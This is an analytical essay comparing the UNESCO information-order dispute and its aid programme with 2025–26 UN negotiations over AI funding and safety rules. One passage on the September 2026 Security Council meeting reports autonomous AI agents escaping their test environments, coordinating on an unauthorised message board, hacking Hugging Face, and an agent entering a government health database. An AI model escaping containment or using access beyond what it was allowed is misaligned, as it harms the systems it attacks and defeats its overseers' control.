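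The American government refused to pay into the common fund because it feared that the two news networks would restrict the free flow of information. It offered instead to finance particular projects that did not raise this worry. Leonard Sussman, an American campaigner for press freedom, also objected that the programme's director would be less independent of M'Bow than UNESCO had promised, that the council might decide by majority instead of consensus, and that some projects would affect the content of news. The Heritage Foundation objected to the words "balance" and "imbalance" in the summary of a Latin American project, which it treated as code words for the new order.

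The developing countries had wanted a common fund so that donors would not choose the projects, though a donor could reasonably hesitate to give money to a council that its opponents might control. India's representative, Maharaja Krishna Rasgotra, complained of the "continuing indifference and reluctance" of countries that had helped to create the programme. Other Western governments preferred to make their own arrangements. West Germany, for instance, paid for work on African news agencies through separate trust funds at UNESCO.

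The clearest measure of the shortage comes from the May 1984 meeting, where the council considered 82 projects that would have cost $10 million and had less than $2 million to spend. It approved 42 of them. If these were of average size, they had to share less than 40 per cent of the roughly $5 million they had requested.

Lack of money also changed the programme's behaviour. William Harley, a consultant to the US State Department, noticed that the council had become more willing to accept Western proposals on how to screen and evaluate projects, and he attributed this to "the stark reality" of the budget. McPhail adds that Washington's announcement that it would leave UNESCO had the same effect. The council was also moving from news agencies towards training, which Western governments had always found easier to support. In 1983 it had endorsed its first private-enterprise project, an independent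 newspaper in Botswana, despite Soviet threats of a veto. The United States, which had paid nothing into the common fund, declared itself "generally satisfied" with the 1984 meeting.

The programme survived, but its grants became very small. The 1982 figures come from M'Bow's report, the 1984 figures from McPhail, and those for the March 2011 grants from Globalnyt (2011), a Danish news site. The last row comes from UNESCO's *Evaluation of the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC)* (2018).

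| Period | Projects | Money for projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 14 | $741,000 | About $53,000 |
| May 1984 | 42 | Under $2 million | Under $48,000 |
| March 2011 | 93 | Over $2.3 million | About $25,000 |
| 2011–17 | 482 | About $9.2 million | $19,000 |

Adjusted for inflation, the programme's average grant in 2011–17 was about a seventh of its 1982 average. Contributions to the Special Account for projects fell from about $2.5 million in 2011 to $600,000 in 2017, and the programme cost a lot to run compared with what it gave away. *The International Programme for the Development of Communication*, an article on the programme's first ten years, called it an acceptable, if small, effort that had quickly fallen short of expectations.

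By 2011 the programme's priorities included promoting freedom of expression, the principle that Western governments had defended against the new order. It had funded almost 2,000 projects by 2018, and some must have been valuable to the radio stations and journalism schools that received them. But developing countries had hoped the programme would transform their communications, and its budget was far too small for that.

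### The UN's plans for AI aid

UN member states have followed a similar path on AI, but with much larger planned sums. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The UN's page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, that he submit a report, and marks it as completed.

In a July 2025 report, António Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI capacity, from those with almost no expertise or computing power to those that develop the leading models (UN, 2025). He proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to help countries in the lowest tier reach the next one in two to four years. The aim was for every country to have a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation.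 He counted 92 member states as vulnerable (least developed, landlocked or small island states). If the fund were divided equally among them, each would get between $11 million and $33 million, which could pay for a national AI centre and its staff for some years, but not for anything close to the data centres of the leading companies.

Guterres suggested several ways to raise the money, all of them voluntary. Large technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, they would need $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. Masmoudi's levy was similar, but companies would have had to pay it. Guterres cited as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments collect that money from passengers.

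He also warned against trusting announcements. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but for several announcements of this kind, nobody had clearly identified where the money would come from. Even if that fund could cover all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent schemes.

According to the United Nations, Guterres told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target for the Global Fund was $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's yearly revenue. He also reported that member states were forming a network to exchange knowledge on capacity-building. In November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he was still describing the fund as a proposal. Two reports on the summit, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) and Xinhua's *Guterres calls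 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), mention no pledges to the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

Some money has appeared outside the fund. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February, and UNDP (2026) described a mission in October to move it from launch to delivery. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the initiative would start in five countries and that most of the fundraising was still to be done.

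The UN also launched an AI Resource Hub at the Geneva Dialogue on 7 July. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026) reported that UN bodies already had 508 AI tools in use, but that they were hard to find and some duplicated others. The Hub is meant to bring them together. This is cheap and sensible, and could save a small ministry weeks of searching, but it adds no funding.

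The South Centre (2026), a Geneva-based policy organisation of developing countries, told the same meeting that governments needed to carry out their multilateral commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress". The IPDC's founders set no targets for money or results against which to measure progress, so no donor could be in default. The South Centre seems to have meant mainly commitments on cooperation and capacity, but its demand would suit a safety commitment equally well.

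### What Washington and Beijing offer

The closest equivalent to Reinhardt's speech is the one Michael Kratsios gave in New Delhi in February 2026, when he rejected global governance of AI and invited other countries to buy American systems. Both men offered technology while refusing rules, but Reinhardt offered assistance, while Kratsios offered exports that the customer pays for. In Geneva the American delegate, Katy Strickland, asked for policies that favour development and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand AI better than governments do. Her point about expertise is fair, but treating industry as a full partner also means that the firms a safety rule would bind would help write the standards.

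The United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping concerned with the supply chain for chips and AI. According to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026), China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Chinese companies also publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which poorer countries can use without a contract. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many governments therefore face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, and the UN process can neither bind the two powers nor compete with their groupings.

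Competition between suppliers may help developing countries. One that dislikes American terms in 2026 can turn to China, whereas in 1982 it could turn to a UNESCO account with almost no money in it. But a government that relies on the United States or China for its models and chips has a reason not to offend that supplier in a vote on safety. I don't expect such a government to announce this motive, so the effect will be hard to measure.

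### Whether aid replaces safety commitments

The evidence that aid can replace rules comes mainly from UNESCO. McPhail concluded that the United States worked to create the IPDC to move the debate from control of the press to training and equipment. The debate did move, and no specific duty on states or media companies followed. But other things changed after 1980, including the American government, and negotiators had dropped the article on state responsibility two years before the programme existed. Aid probably made it easier for developing countries to accept the loss of the rule without being its main cause.

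There is less of a rule to give up in AI governance. Governments that answered the UN's questionnaire had already put capacity first, and the call to action from the Bridgetown safety summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. A donor might therefore avoid a testing duty by promising capacity alone, without mentioning the duty.

There is also evidence that aid can support rules. In July 2026 the Panel reported that models are less safe in languages with little digital text. In its November brief on capacity-building, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel added that tests written with native speakers let a country check a system for itself. A government without such tests could accept a duty to keep unsafe systems off its market but have no way to fulfil it. Guterres's report listed legislators and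 regulators who know enough to write effective laws as part of the minimum capacity. Money can also affect votes, as it did when Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November.

Surprisingly, the IPDC began as an aid programme that substituted for rules but ended up helping to monitor governments. Its work on attacks against journalists helped to produce a UN plan of action and a system under which UNESCO's Director-General reports on journalists' safety and on impunity for their attackers. UNESCO's evaluator judged that some of the programme's most important results could not have come about in any other way. Governments trusted its measuring tools because a council of states had endorsed them, and civil society groups could use its support to work on sensitive subjects. These findings need some caution because UNESCO commissioned the evaluation. The programme also took about thirty years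 to reach this monitoring role, which would be far too slow for a rule on dangerous AI.

The most important factor is probably whether the money and the duty are in the same agreement. The ozone treaty's fund paid developing countries for the cost of obeying a specific rule, whereas the IPDC paid for useful projects after the rule had been dropped. In Bridgetown, Guterres took a step towards the first model by asking states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and finish them within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. If governments negotiate these parts together, states that want the support will have a reason to defend the testing. If they instead send the support to a fund and the testing to a working group, the fund could end up like the IPDC, paying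 for projects without a rule, and testing might never become a duty.

The United States and China do not need the UN's money, so aid cannot buy their compliance, however well its terms are drafted. It can only strengthen the countries that use American and Chinese companies' products. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She replied that it had to be "a condition of the sale". To use such a switch well, Barbados would need people who could recognise an emergency in a system that a foreign company built and runs. A fund for AI capacity could pay their salaries.

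## How rules came to be described as barriers to freedom and development

While diplomats bargained over aid, newspaper publishers tried to reframe the dispute. Developing countries had complained that a few agencies controlled the news. The publishers answered that governments were trying to control the press, and by the early 1980s few American newspaper readers would have seen the dispute described any other way. American officials now make a similar argument about AI, warning that international rules threaten liberty. They have added the claim that a focus on safety would shut poor countries out of the AI economy.

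### The publishers' campaign

American newspaper publishers founded the World Press Freedom Committee in 1976, with support from the Inter-American Press Association. Nordenstreng recounts that its first campaign was against a UNESCO conference on communication policies in Latin America and the Caribbean, held that July in San José, Costa Rica.

A national communication policy is a government's overall plan for its media and networks. It may cover which districts get telephone lines, who may broadcast and whether the state pays for a news agency. Every government makes such decisions, and the United States had licensed radio stations since the 1920s. But a plan that also covers newspapers could become a way to control them, and the publishers focused on that danger. Nordenstreng, who considered UNESCO's line only modestly "anti-imperialist", concedes that the committee made the idea of a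 national policy controversial and slowed UNESCO's programme.

In San José, the publishers had to base their case on what a policy might become. In Nairobi three months later, they could point to the Soviet-backed article on state responsibility, which would have given governments a reason to supervise newspapers. Editors could then present the rest of the new order, including its requests for cables and training, as the work of the article's supporters.

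### Protecting journalists and licensing them

The dispute over licensing journalists grew out of efforts to protect them, an aim that nobody opposed. Governments and armed groups were jailing and killing reporters, and in the 1978 Mass Media Declaration UNESCO's members asked for journalists to have "protection guaranteeing them the best conditions for the exercise of their profession".

Anyone who protects journalists has to know who they are. If soldiers at a checkpoint must let reporters through, the reporters need a card, and whoever issues the card can also refuse it or take it back. At a UNESCO meeting in Paris in February 1981, Pierre Gaborit, a French political scientist, proposed an international commission that would issue such cards and could withdraw one from a journalist who broke accepted rules of professional ethics. Western press organisations saw this as a form of licensing.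 The meeting did not adopt the plan.

UNESCO's members never adopted a text that provided for licensing journalists. The 1978 declaration called for journalists to be protected without saying who would protect them. The MacBride Commission declined to recommend licences. It also opposed special privileges for journalists, because it thought they would be safe only where everyone's rights were protected. The Belgrade resolution called journalists' freedom "inseparable from responsibility", a phrase censors could have quoted, but it set up no body to judge whether journalists had acted responsibly. Critics were right that people at UNESCO were discussing licences, but any who wrote that UNESCO had approved them were mistaken.

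In May 1981, three months after the Paris meeting, journalists and publishers from about twenty countries met in Talloires, France, at a conference that the World Press Freedom Committee had organised with Tufts University. Their Declaration of Talloires opposed the licensing of journalists by any national or international body and rejected an international code of journalistic ethics, arguing that views were too varied to make one possible. It also refused special protection for journalists, opposed proposals that would "control journalists in the name of protecting them", and asked UNESCO to "abandon attempts to regulate news content and formulate rules for the press".

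The declaration also acknowledged that media in many countries had not benefited enough from new technology, and it supported efforts to correct this imbalance. The publishers accepted the New Delhi ministers' complaint about the means of producing news but rejected any influence over its content. Editorial writers paid much more attention to the rejection.

Compulsory licensing of journalists did exist at the time, in Latin American laws that UNESCO had not written. Costa Rica required working journalists to belong to a professional college, and in 1983 its courts convicted Stephen Schmidt, an American reporter, of practising without membership. In November 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that such a requirement violated the American Convention on Human Rights if it denied anyone full use of the news media. The publishers were therefore right that licensing was a danger.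 But here an international treaty restrained a national law, which doesn't fit well with their wider suspicion of international rules.

### What American newspapers reported

A. H. Raskin of the National News Council, an American body that heard complaints about the press, studied about 450 newspaper stories and 200 editorials on the 1980 Belgrade conference. He published the results in the *Journal of Communication* in 1981. Delegates had spent weeks on UNESCO's whole programme, most of which concerned education, science and culture, but the news stories were about the dispute over the press. Raskin found none about UNESCO's work on subjects such as literacy or the protection of historic monuments. Most of the editorials were hostile to UNESCO.

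The study measured which stories editors selected, not whether those stories were accurate. Editors usually favor stories about conflict over stories about literacy budgets, but they were also a party to this dispute. A reader who knew UNESCO only from these clippings would have thought its main business was controlling journalists.

Nordenstreng calls the campaign against the new order a "Big Lie", saying that the order was meant to widen freedom of information by making the flow more balanced and diverse, and that private media owners attacked it as a curb on freedom. Nordenstreng adds that no Third World dictator ever used the new order as an excuse for suppressing the media. That is a large claim, and even if it is true it proves little, because dictators could suppress the media without a UNESCO resolution. The World Press Freedom Committee describes the same events as "an eventually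 successful global struggle" against authoritarian proposals. Supporters of that view can point to the article on state responsibility and to Gaborit's card, though UNESCO's members adopted neither.

The diplomats who negotiated the article away deserve part of the credit for that. "Big Lie" also overstates the case, because the drafts that alarmed the publishers existed. The campaign was fairly accurate about the drafts but misleading about the texts governments finally agreed to, and it made it harder for readers to learn that those texts had replaced the drafts.

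### The American argument on AI

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. Michael Kratsios of the White House, who has since made most of the American speeches on the subject, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that he listed concern about existential risk, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", among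 "ideological fixations" that endanger progress.

The warning about tyranny follows the Talloires reasoning that a body strong enough to protect people can also control them. But the publishers could name the commission that would have issued the cards, while Kratsios named no UN body with comparable powers over AI.

He added the development argument on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said governments that focus on safety and hypothetical dangers weaken competition, protect leading companies and shut developing countries out of "full participation in the AI economy". He welcomed the summits' renaming from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact". He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", although its first session was more than four months away.

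On 25 June 2026 the United States presented its own text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, at the second summit of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on chips and AI, in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, who presented it, said that "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said the State Department's "innovation sovereignty" was a better aim. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the same meeting that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and at China's new AI organisation. He said more than 20 countries supported the initiative.

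Washington can use the declaration as the publishers used the Declaration of Talloires, which they could cite whenever UNESCO's members discussed the media. But the Talloires signatories spoke for themselves, whereas Kratsios, when he says that safety policy isolates developing countries, is speaking for governments that were present and had their own speeches to make.

### What China and Russia call a barrier

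Chinese officials also complain of barriers to development, but they mean American ones. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to Washington's phrase for its controls on technology exports. He asked states not to overstretch the concept of national security and to remove artificial technological barriers. He also supported a central role for the UN in governing AI and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

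Fu Cong, China's ambassador, repeated most of this a year later. According to Xinhua, he told the Council on 23 September 2026 that the world should give development and security equal weight. He said every country had the right to choose its AI products, and that exclusive "small circles" that forced countries to take sides harmed the development of smaller states. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He made the point about national security again on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In July, Beijing had submitted a position paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting in New York. In the state-run Global Times, Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) presented it as a call for equal sovereignty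 over AI.

China can support UN governance and attack export controls without contradicting itself, because the controls are American law and the UN had no part in them. Giving equal weight to development and safety does not help a government decide whether to allow the release of a model that would be both useful and dangerous, however reasonable it sounds. China could also easily extend its complaint about national security to a safety commitment. If states agreed to stop companies from exporting models that could help someone make a pathogen, Beijing might call that a technological barrier as well. Fu's speech encouraged open-source AI, which Chinese companies use to win customers abroad, and a limit on releasing powerful models would hurt those companies more than anything China has so far accepted at the UN.

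Russia's objection is about who decides. In September 2025 its delegate said that general questions about AI fell outside the Security Council's mandate and that Western states held too many of the Council's seats. He called the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris unrepresentative, because most developing countries had not been invited to Seoul. He also described the regulatory system the West was promoting as "dangerous and harmful", because it divided uses of AI into good and bad, and asked who would decide which uses were responsible. Rosemary Righter and other Western critics had asked almost the same question about the new information order: who would decide which news was accurate?

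A year later Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. He added that international dialogue had to be between governments and based on consensus, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua. Two months later Russia put its own draft on AI governance to a vote in the Second Committee, over the objections of 57 states.

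Under national control, a safety commitment could still set common aims, but no outsider could check whether a state had met them. This would matter little to a government with few advanced models to inspect. The United States and China would also avoid outside inspection, so Russia's position protects Washington from the kind of duty Kratsios opposes.

### What developing countries asked for

Many of the countries that Kratsios later described as victims of safety policy spoke in the September 2025 debate, which makes it a good test of the American claim. Four of their speakers asked for global standards or rules on AI, and none of the four called safety rules a barrier to development. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, asked for clear global standards and equal access to AI, and warned of "digital colonialism". Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework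 and independent audits. Pakistan's defence minister asked for "legal guardrails", and for developing countries to have the capacity and the voice to shape them. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power" over everyone else.

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave the figures behind these demands. Internet coverage was 38 per cent in Africa and more than 68 per cent worldwide. The continent had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of global capacity to store and process data. Attaf said Africa refused to become "a lab rat" for new technologies, especially in military use. African governments might therefore welcome a rule that made developers test their systems before exporting them, even though those governments put capacity first when the UN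 asked for their priorities.

Larger developing countries with their own technology industries are harder to classify. India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that preferred "innovation over restraint" and proposed no separate AI law for the time being, which is close to the American view. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI according to risk. But both countries belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Russia and China, and both signed its leaders' July 2025 statement in Rio de Janeiro, which put the UN at the centre of AI governance.

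The Group of 77 and China accommodates all these positions by asking for both capacity and comprehensive frameworks. India can read this as a request for computing power, and Brazil can read it as a request for law. The bloc has not had to choose because nobody has asked it to accept or reject a specific duty.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. Speakers had mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches to the General Assembly that season, up from five speeches four years earlier.

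Two incidents had given the subject some urgency. In July, a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

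The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age and asked the international community to regulate it. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Four experts and executives briefed the ministers, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their requests:

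- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are, for fast reporting and classification of incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and experts could warn one another of threats.
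- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company the agents had attacked, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do. He thought that concentrated power was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and asked for wider use of open-source tools.

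These proposals are more specific than almost anything in the UN's own texts. A duty to notify other governments of an incident would be easy to check once states had agreed what counts as one, which is why Bengio's request for a definition matters. Amodei's example of a narrow agreement would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means. The agreement would become a real safety commitment only if states also made developers test their models for the ability to help make these weapons and block it, and it would then depend mostly on the verification Amodei requested.

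Kratsios answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. But the administration had agreed with China that month on a channel for AI incidents, so it objected less to the content of Altman's second request than to making the UN responsible for it.

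Fu Cong warned the Council against "digital hegemony", without naming a country. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not prevent disaster on their own, and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that the cost of hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia has no frontier developer to protect, and Brown did not treat delay as a benefit to poor countries.

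### Which rules would cost poorer countries

The development-barrier argument treats rules on AI as one thing, although their costs fall on different people.

| Rule | Who would pay most of the cost | Likely effect on poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| A different AI law in every country | Companies that sell across borders, especially small ones | Higher prices, and fewer products in small markets |
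| Requirements to keep data or computing within the country | Suppliers and their customers | High costs where power and chips are scarce, in return for some control |
| Tests of the most capable models before release | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese | A small rise in price and some delay |
| Limits on publishing the weights of powerful models | Open-weight developers and their users | Loss of the cheapest route to independence |
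| Reports of serious incidents | Developers and large users | Little cost, and earlier warnings |
| A duty on every state to test models for itself | Each government | A heavy burden without money or shared tests |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American technology lobby, made the fullest case on costs in its submission to the Dialogue. It objected to divergent national laws, limits on moving data across borders, requirements to use local data centres, forced disclosure of source code, and payments for training on publicly available data, arguing that they burden small firms and developing economies in particular. It gave no figures, but some of its reasoning is sound. Advanced data centres need scarce chips and new supplies of power and cooling, and a small country that insisted on having its own could wait years for a worse service.

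But most of the rules on that list have little to do with preventing serious harm. Governments adopt data and computing requirements largely to protect their sovereignty, and developing countries want some of them. The lobby's complaint about divergent laws supports a common standard, since one test that every country accepted would be cheaper than fifty national ones. CCIA wants such standards to be voluntary and to come from technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It does not want the Dialogue "to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes".

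Testing the strongest models would cost poorer countries very little. If independent tests of one model cost $50 million, a generous estimate, and its developer earned $20 billion a year, the tests would take 0.25% of revenue. If the company passed on the whole amount, a customer in Accra who paid $20 a month would pay five cents more a month, or fifty cents more if the company released ten such models a year. Delay would probably do more harm. A hospital loses out when it has to wait a month for a better diagnostic model, so a testing rule should set a deadline for the testers as well as the developer.

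Kratsios is right that fixed compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones and can entrench incumbents. A threshold that exempts weaker models would avoid most of this problem. The incumbents, mostly American and Chinese, are also well entrenched without any rules.

His argument is strongest against limits on open-weight models, which he did not mention in the passages about developing countries. A ban on releasing the most capable models would leave a ministry in a poor country with older models or a foreign supplier. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the withheld models could do. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would endanger the ministry's own country, which probably has fewer laboratories and hospital beds to respond with than the country that built the model.

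A treaty that gave every state the same duties would also be hard on poorer governments. Attaf told the Council that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. A government without a regulator might sign such a treaty, break it immediately and be blamed. Shared tests that governments could rely on without repeating them would remove much of the burden.

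Unsafe systems also cost importing countries money that the purchase price doesn't include. Frauds like the East African one the Panel described are part of that cost. When an agent enters a government database, officials must find out what it read, repair the system and tell the public, and they depend on the developer for records of what the agent did. Australia has specialists who can do this. Many of the governments that spoke in September 2025 would have to hire such specialists, possibly from the country that sold the system.

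### Developers who ask for rules

The two disputes differ most in what the industry wants. Almost all newspaper publishers and news agencies opposed UNESCO's rules, and the American government carried their objection into the negotiations. On AI, the White House resists international rules, while the heads of some leading American companies ask for them. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," Altman told the Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

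Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that AI companies had long asked governments to act quickly, but not in ways that slowed development. But that September, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details.

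The different situations of publishers and AI developers explain some of this. UNESCO's critics feared that governments would regulate news, which was the publishers' product, and no newspaper expected another newspaper's mistakes to destroy it. An AI developer that spends months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a rule that binds both benefits the more careful company. That company also has to fear that an accident at a competitor could bring severe regulation on the whole industry.

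A sceptic could say that companies that help write standards can write them to suit themselves, and that companies risk little by asking for global rules that their own government is blocking. CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, asked the UN to avoid binding outcomes in the same year that Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, endorsed a slower pace. Governments will learn more about the companies' intentions from how the companies act when a legislature considers a specific duty.

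Even so, the developers' requests weaken the American objection, whereas the delegates who sought a new information order at UNESCO had no similar proposal from the Associated Press to cite. Two days before the Security Council met, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join and that the call echoed a proposal from Anthropic, an American company.

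## What the withdrawals from UNESCO changed

American officials have so far attacked international rules on AI from inside the UN. At UNESCO, the Reagan administration gave notice in 1983 that it would withdraw, and left a year later. The effect of that exit matters for AI because governments may drop a safety commitment to keep a major power from walking out. They have good reason to fear a walkout if the exit destroyed the new information order, and less reason if the order was already failing.

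### A year's notice

On 28 December 1983 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, notified M'Bow that the United States would leave UNESCO. According to Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*, M'Bow barely glanced at the three-page letter and said he would read it with great interest. Gregory Newell, an assistant secretary of state, justified the decision by saying that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with", was hostile to a free society, "especially a free market and a free press", and had a budget that was growing without restraint.

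The charge of politicisation went back to 1974, when the General Conference passed three resolutions condemning Israel and Congress stopped paying American dues. In 1976 the Conference let Israel join UNESCO's European group. *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh, 2003), a study written for Congress, reports that Congress had meanwhile paid only the $3.5 million the United States needed to keep its vote, and then cleared the arrears in stages. Two of the resolutions stayed in force, but officials in Washington could remember that withholding money had partly worked. By 1983 they also objected to UNESCO's emphasis on the rights of peoples over those of individuals, and to its spending on disarmament projects that they regarded as subsidising Soviet propaganda.

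The complaint about the free press mainly concerned the new information order. Congress had already barred the government from paying US dues to UNESCO if it implemented any policy to license journalists or impose a compulsory code of ethics on them. The United States left even though UNESCO never did either and the ban never applied.

The final budget dispute was over a small sum. The Reagan administration wanted every UN agency to stop growing. At the 1983 General Conference, the United States and five allies proposed a two-year budget of $360.6 million. The Conference accepted a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1 (the United States), with 10 abstentions. The United States paid a quarter of the dues, so its share of the difference was about $3.5 million over two years. The two sides also disagreed about whether the budget had grown. The administration calculated real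 growth of 3.8 to 5.5 per cent, while M'Bow told Shultz that the budget had fallen by 13 per cent in constant dollars. McHugh attributes the gap to their use of different currencies and price levels.

Shultz had written that the United States might reconsider if it saw significant improvement, so UNESCO's members had 1984 to persuade it to stay. In March the State Department appointed 13 people to monitor their efforts. In May M'Bow proposed letting an American subordinate appoint some of the professional staff and setting up working groups on duplication, budgeting and management. The Executive Board formed a reform committee, endorsed its recommendations and asked for no budget growth in 1986–87.

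Washington was slow to make its demands specific. An agenda that the CIA has since declassified lists a letter of 13 July 1984 in which Newell made detailed suggestions to M'Bow, but by then more than half the notice year had passed. A year after the notice, according to Kroeger, Leonard Sussman complained that the United States had not given "even its closest allies" a specific list of grievances. Sussman had criticised UNESCO's communication aid programme, but he wanted the United States to stay and fight for reform.

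Newell told Congress that the reforms were inadequate. He said that UNESCO had not set up the means to carry out the committee's recommendations or cut the programmes that Washington disliked, and that the zero-growth resolution allowed an increase of 2 per cent. He also complained that members had rejected American proposals to protect the interests of Western governments, which were in the minority. The monitoring panel listed several concrete steps but found no substantial change. Shultz confirmed the decision to withdraw on 20 December, and the United States left on the last day of 1984.

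### What the auditors found

Two committees of the House of Representatives had asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to examine how M'Bow's staff ran UNESCO. GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984), published a month before the US withdrawal, describes how M'Bow made most of the important decisions and many of the routine ones. He approved between 480 and 600 contract extensions a year and granted 359 promotions in 1983. He had left the post of deputy empty for nearly three years.

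UNESCO took almost a year on average to fill a professional post. In 1983 it hired 2,362 temporary workers and consultants, some of whom covered vacant posts. One of Director-General M'Bow's own working groups found that 57 of UNESCO's 186 subprogrammes contained overlapping activities, budgeted at $11.5 million for 1984–85. GAO also found that $17,800 from an aid account had gone to a member of the Executive Board, which was supposed to supervise M'Bow.

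These faults were serious, but the member states could have corrected most of them through closer supervision, and UNESCO's external auditors had certified its financial reports as accurate. The committees had asked GAO about management, staff, programmes, budgeting and spending, so its findings support the American complaint about mismanagement but have no bearing on the charges about Israel or the press.

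### The missing money, and the states that followed

US dues to UNESCO were $43.1 million for each year of the 1984–85 budget, according to M'Bow's report to the Executive Board, which *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1985) reproduces alongside the official letters. Because the United States left halfway through the two-year budget, UNESCO stood to lose about 11.5 per cent of its planned spending, and a quarter of all dues in later budgets. Three of the four lawyers M'Bow consulted thought the United States still owed its 1985 dues, since the Conference had approved a single budget for both years. Shultz wrote that UNESCO owed the United States more than the United States owed UNESCO. UNESCO did have a large surplus to return to its members, mainly because the dollar had risen against the French franc, in which it paid many of its bills.

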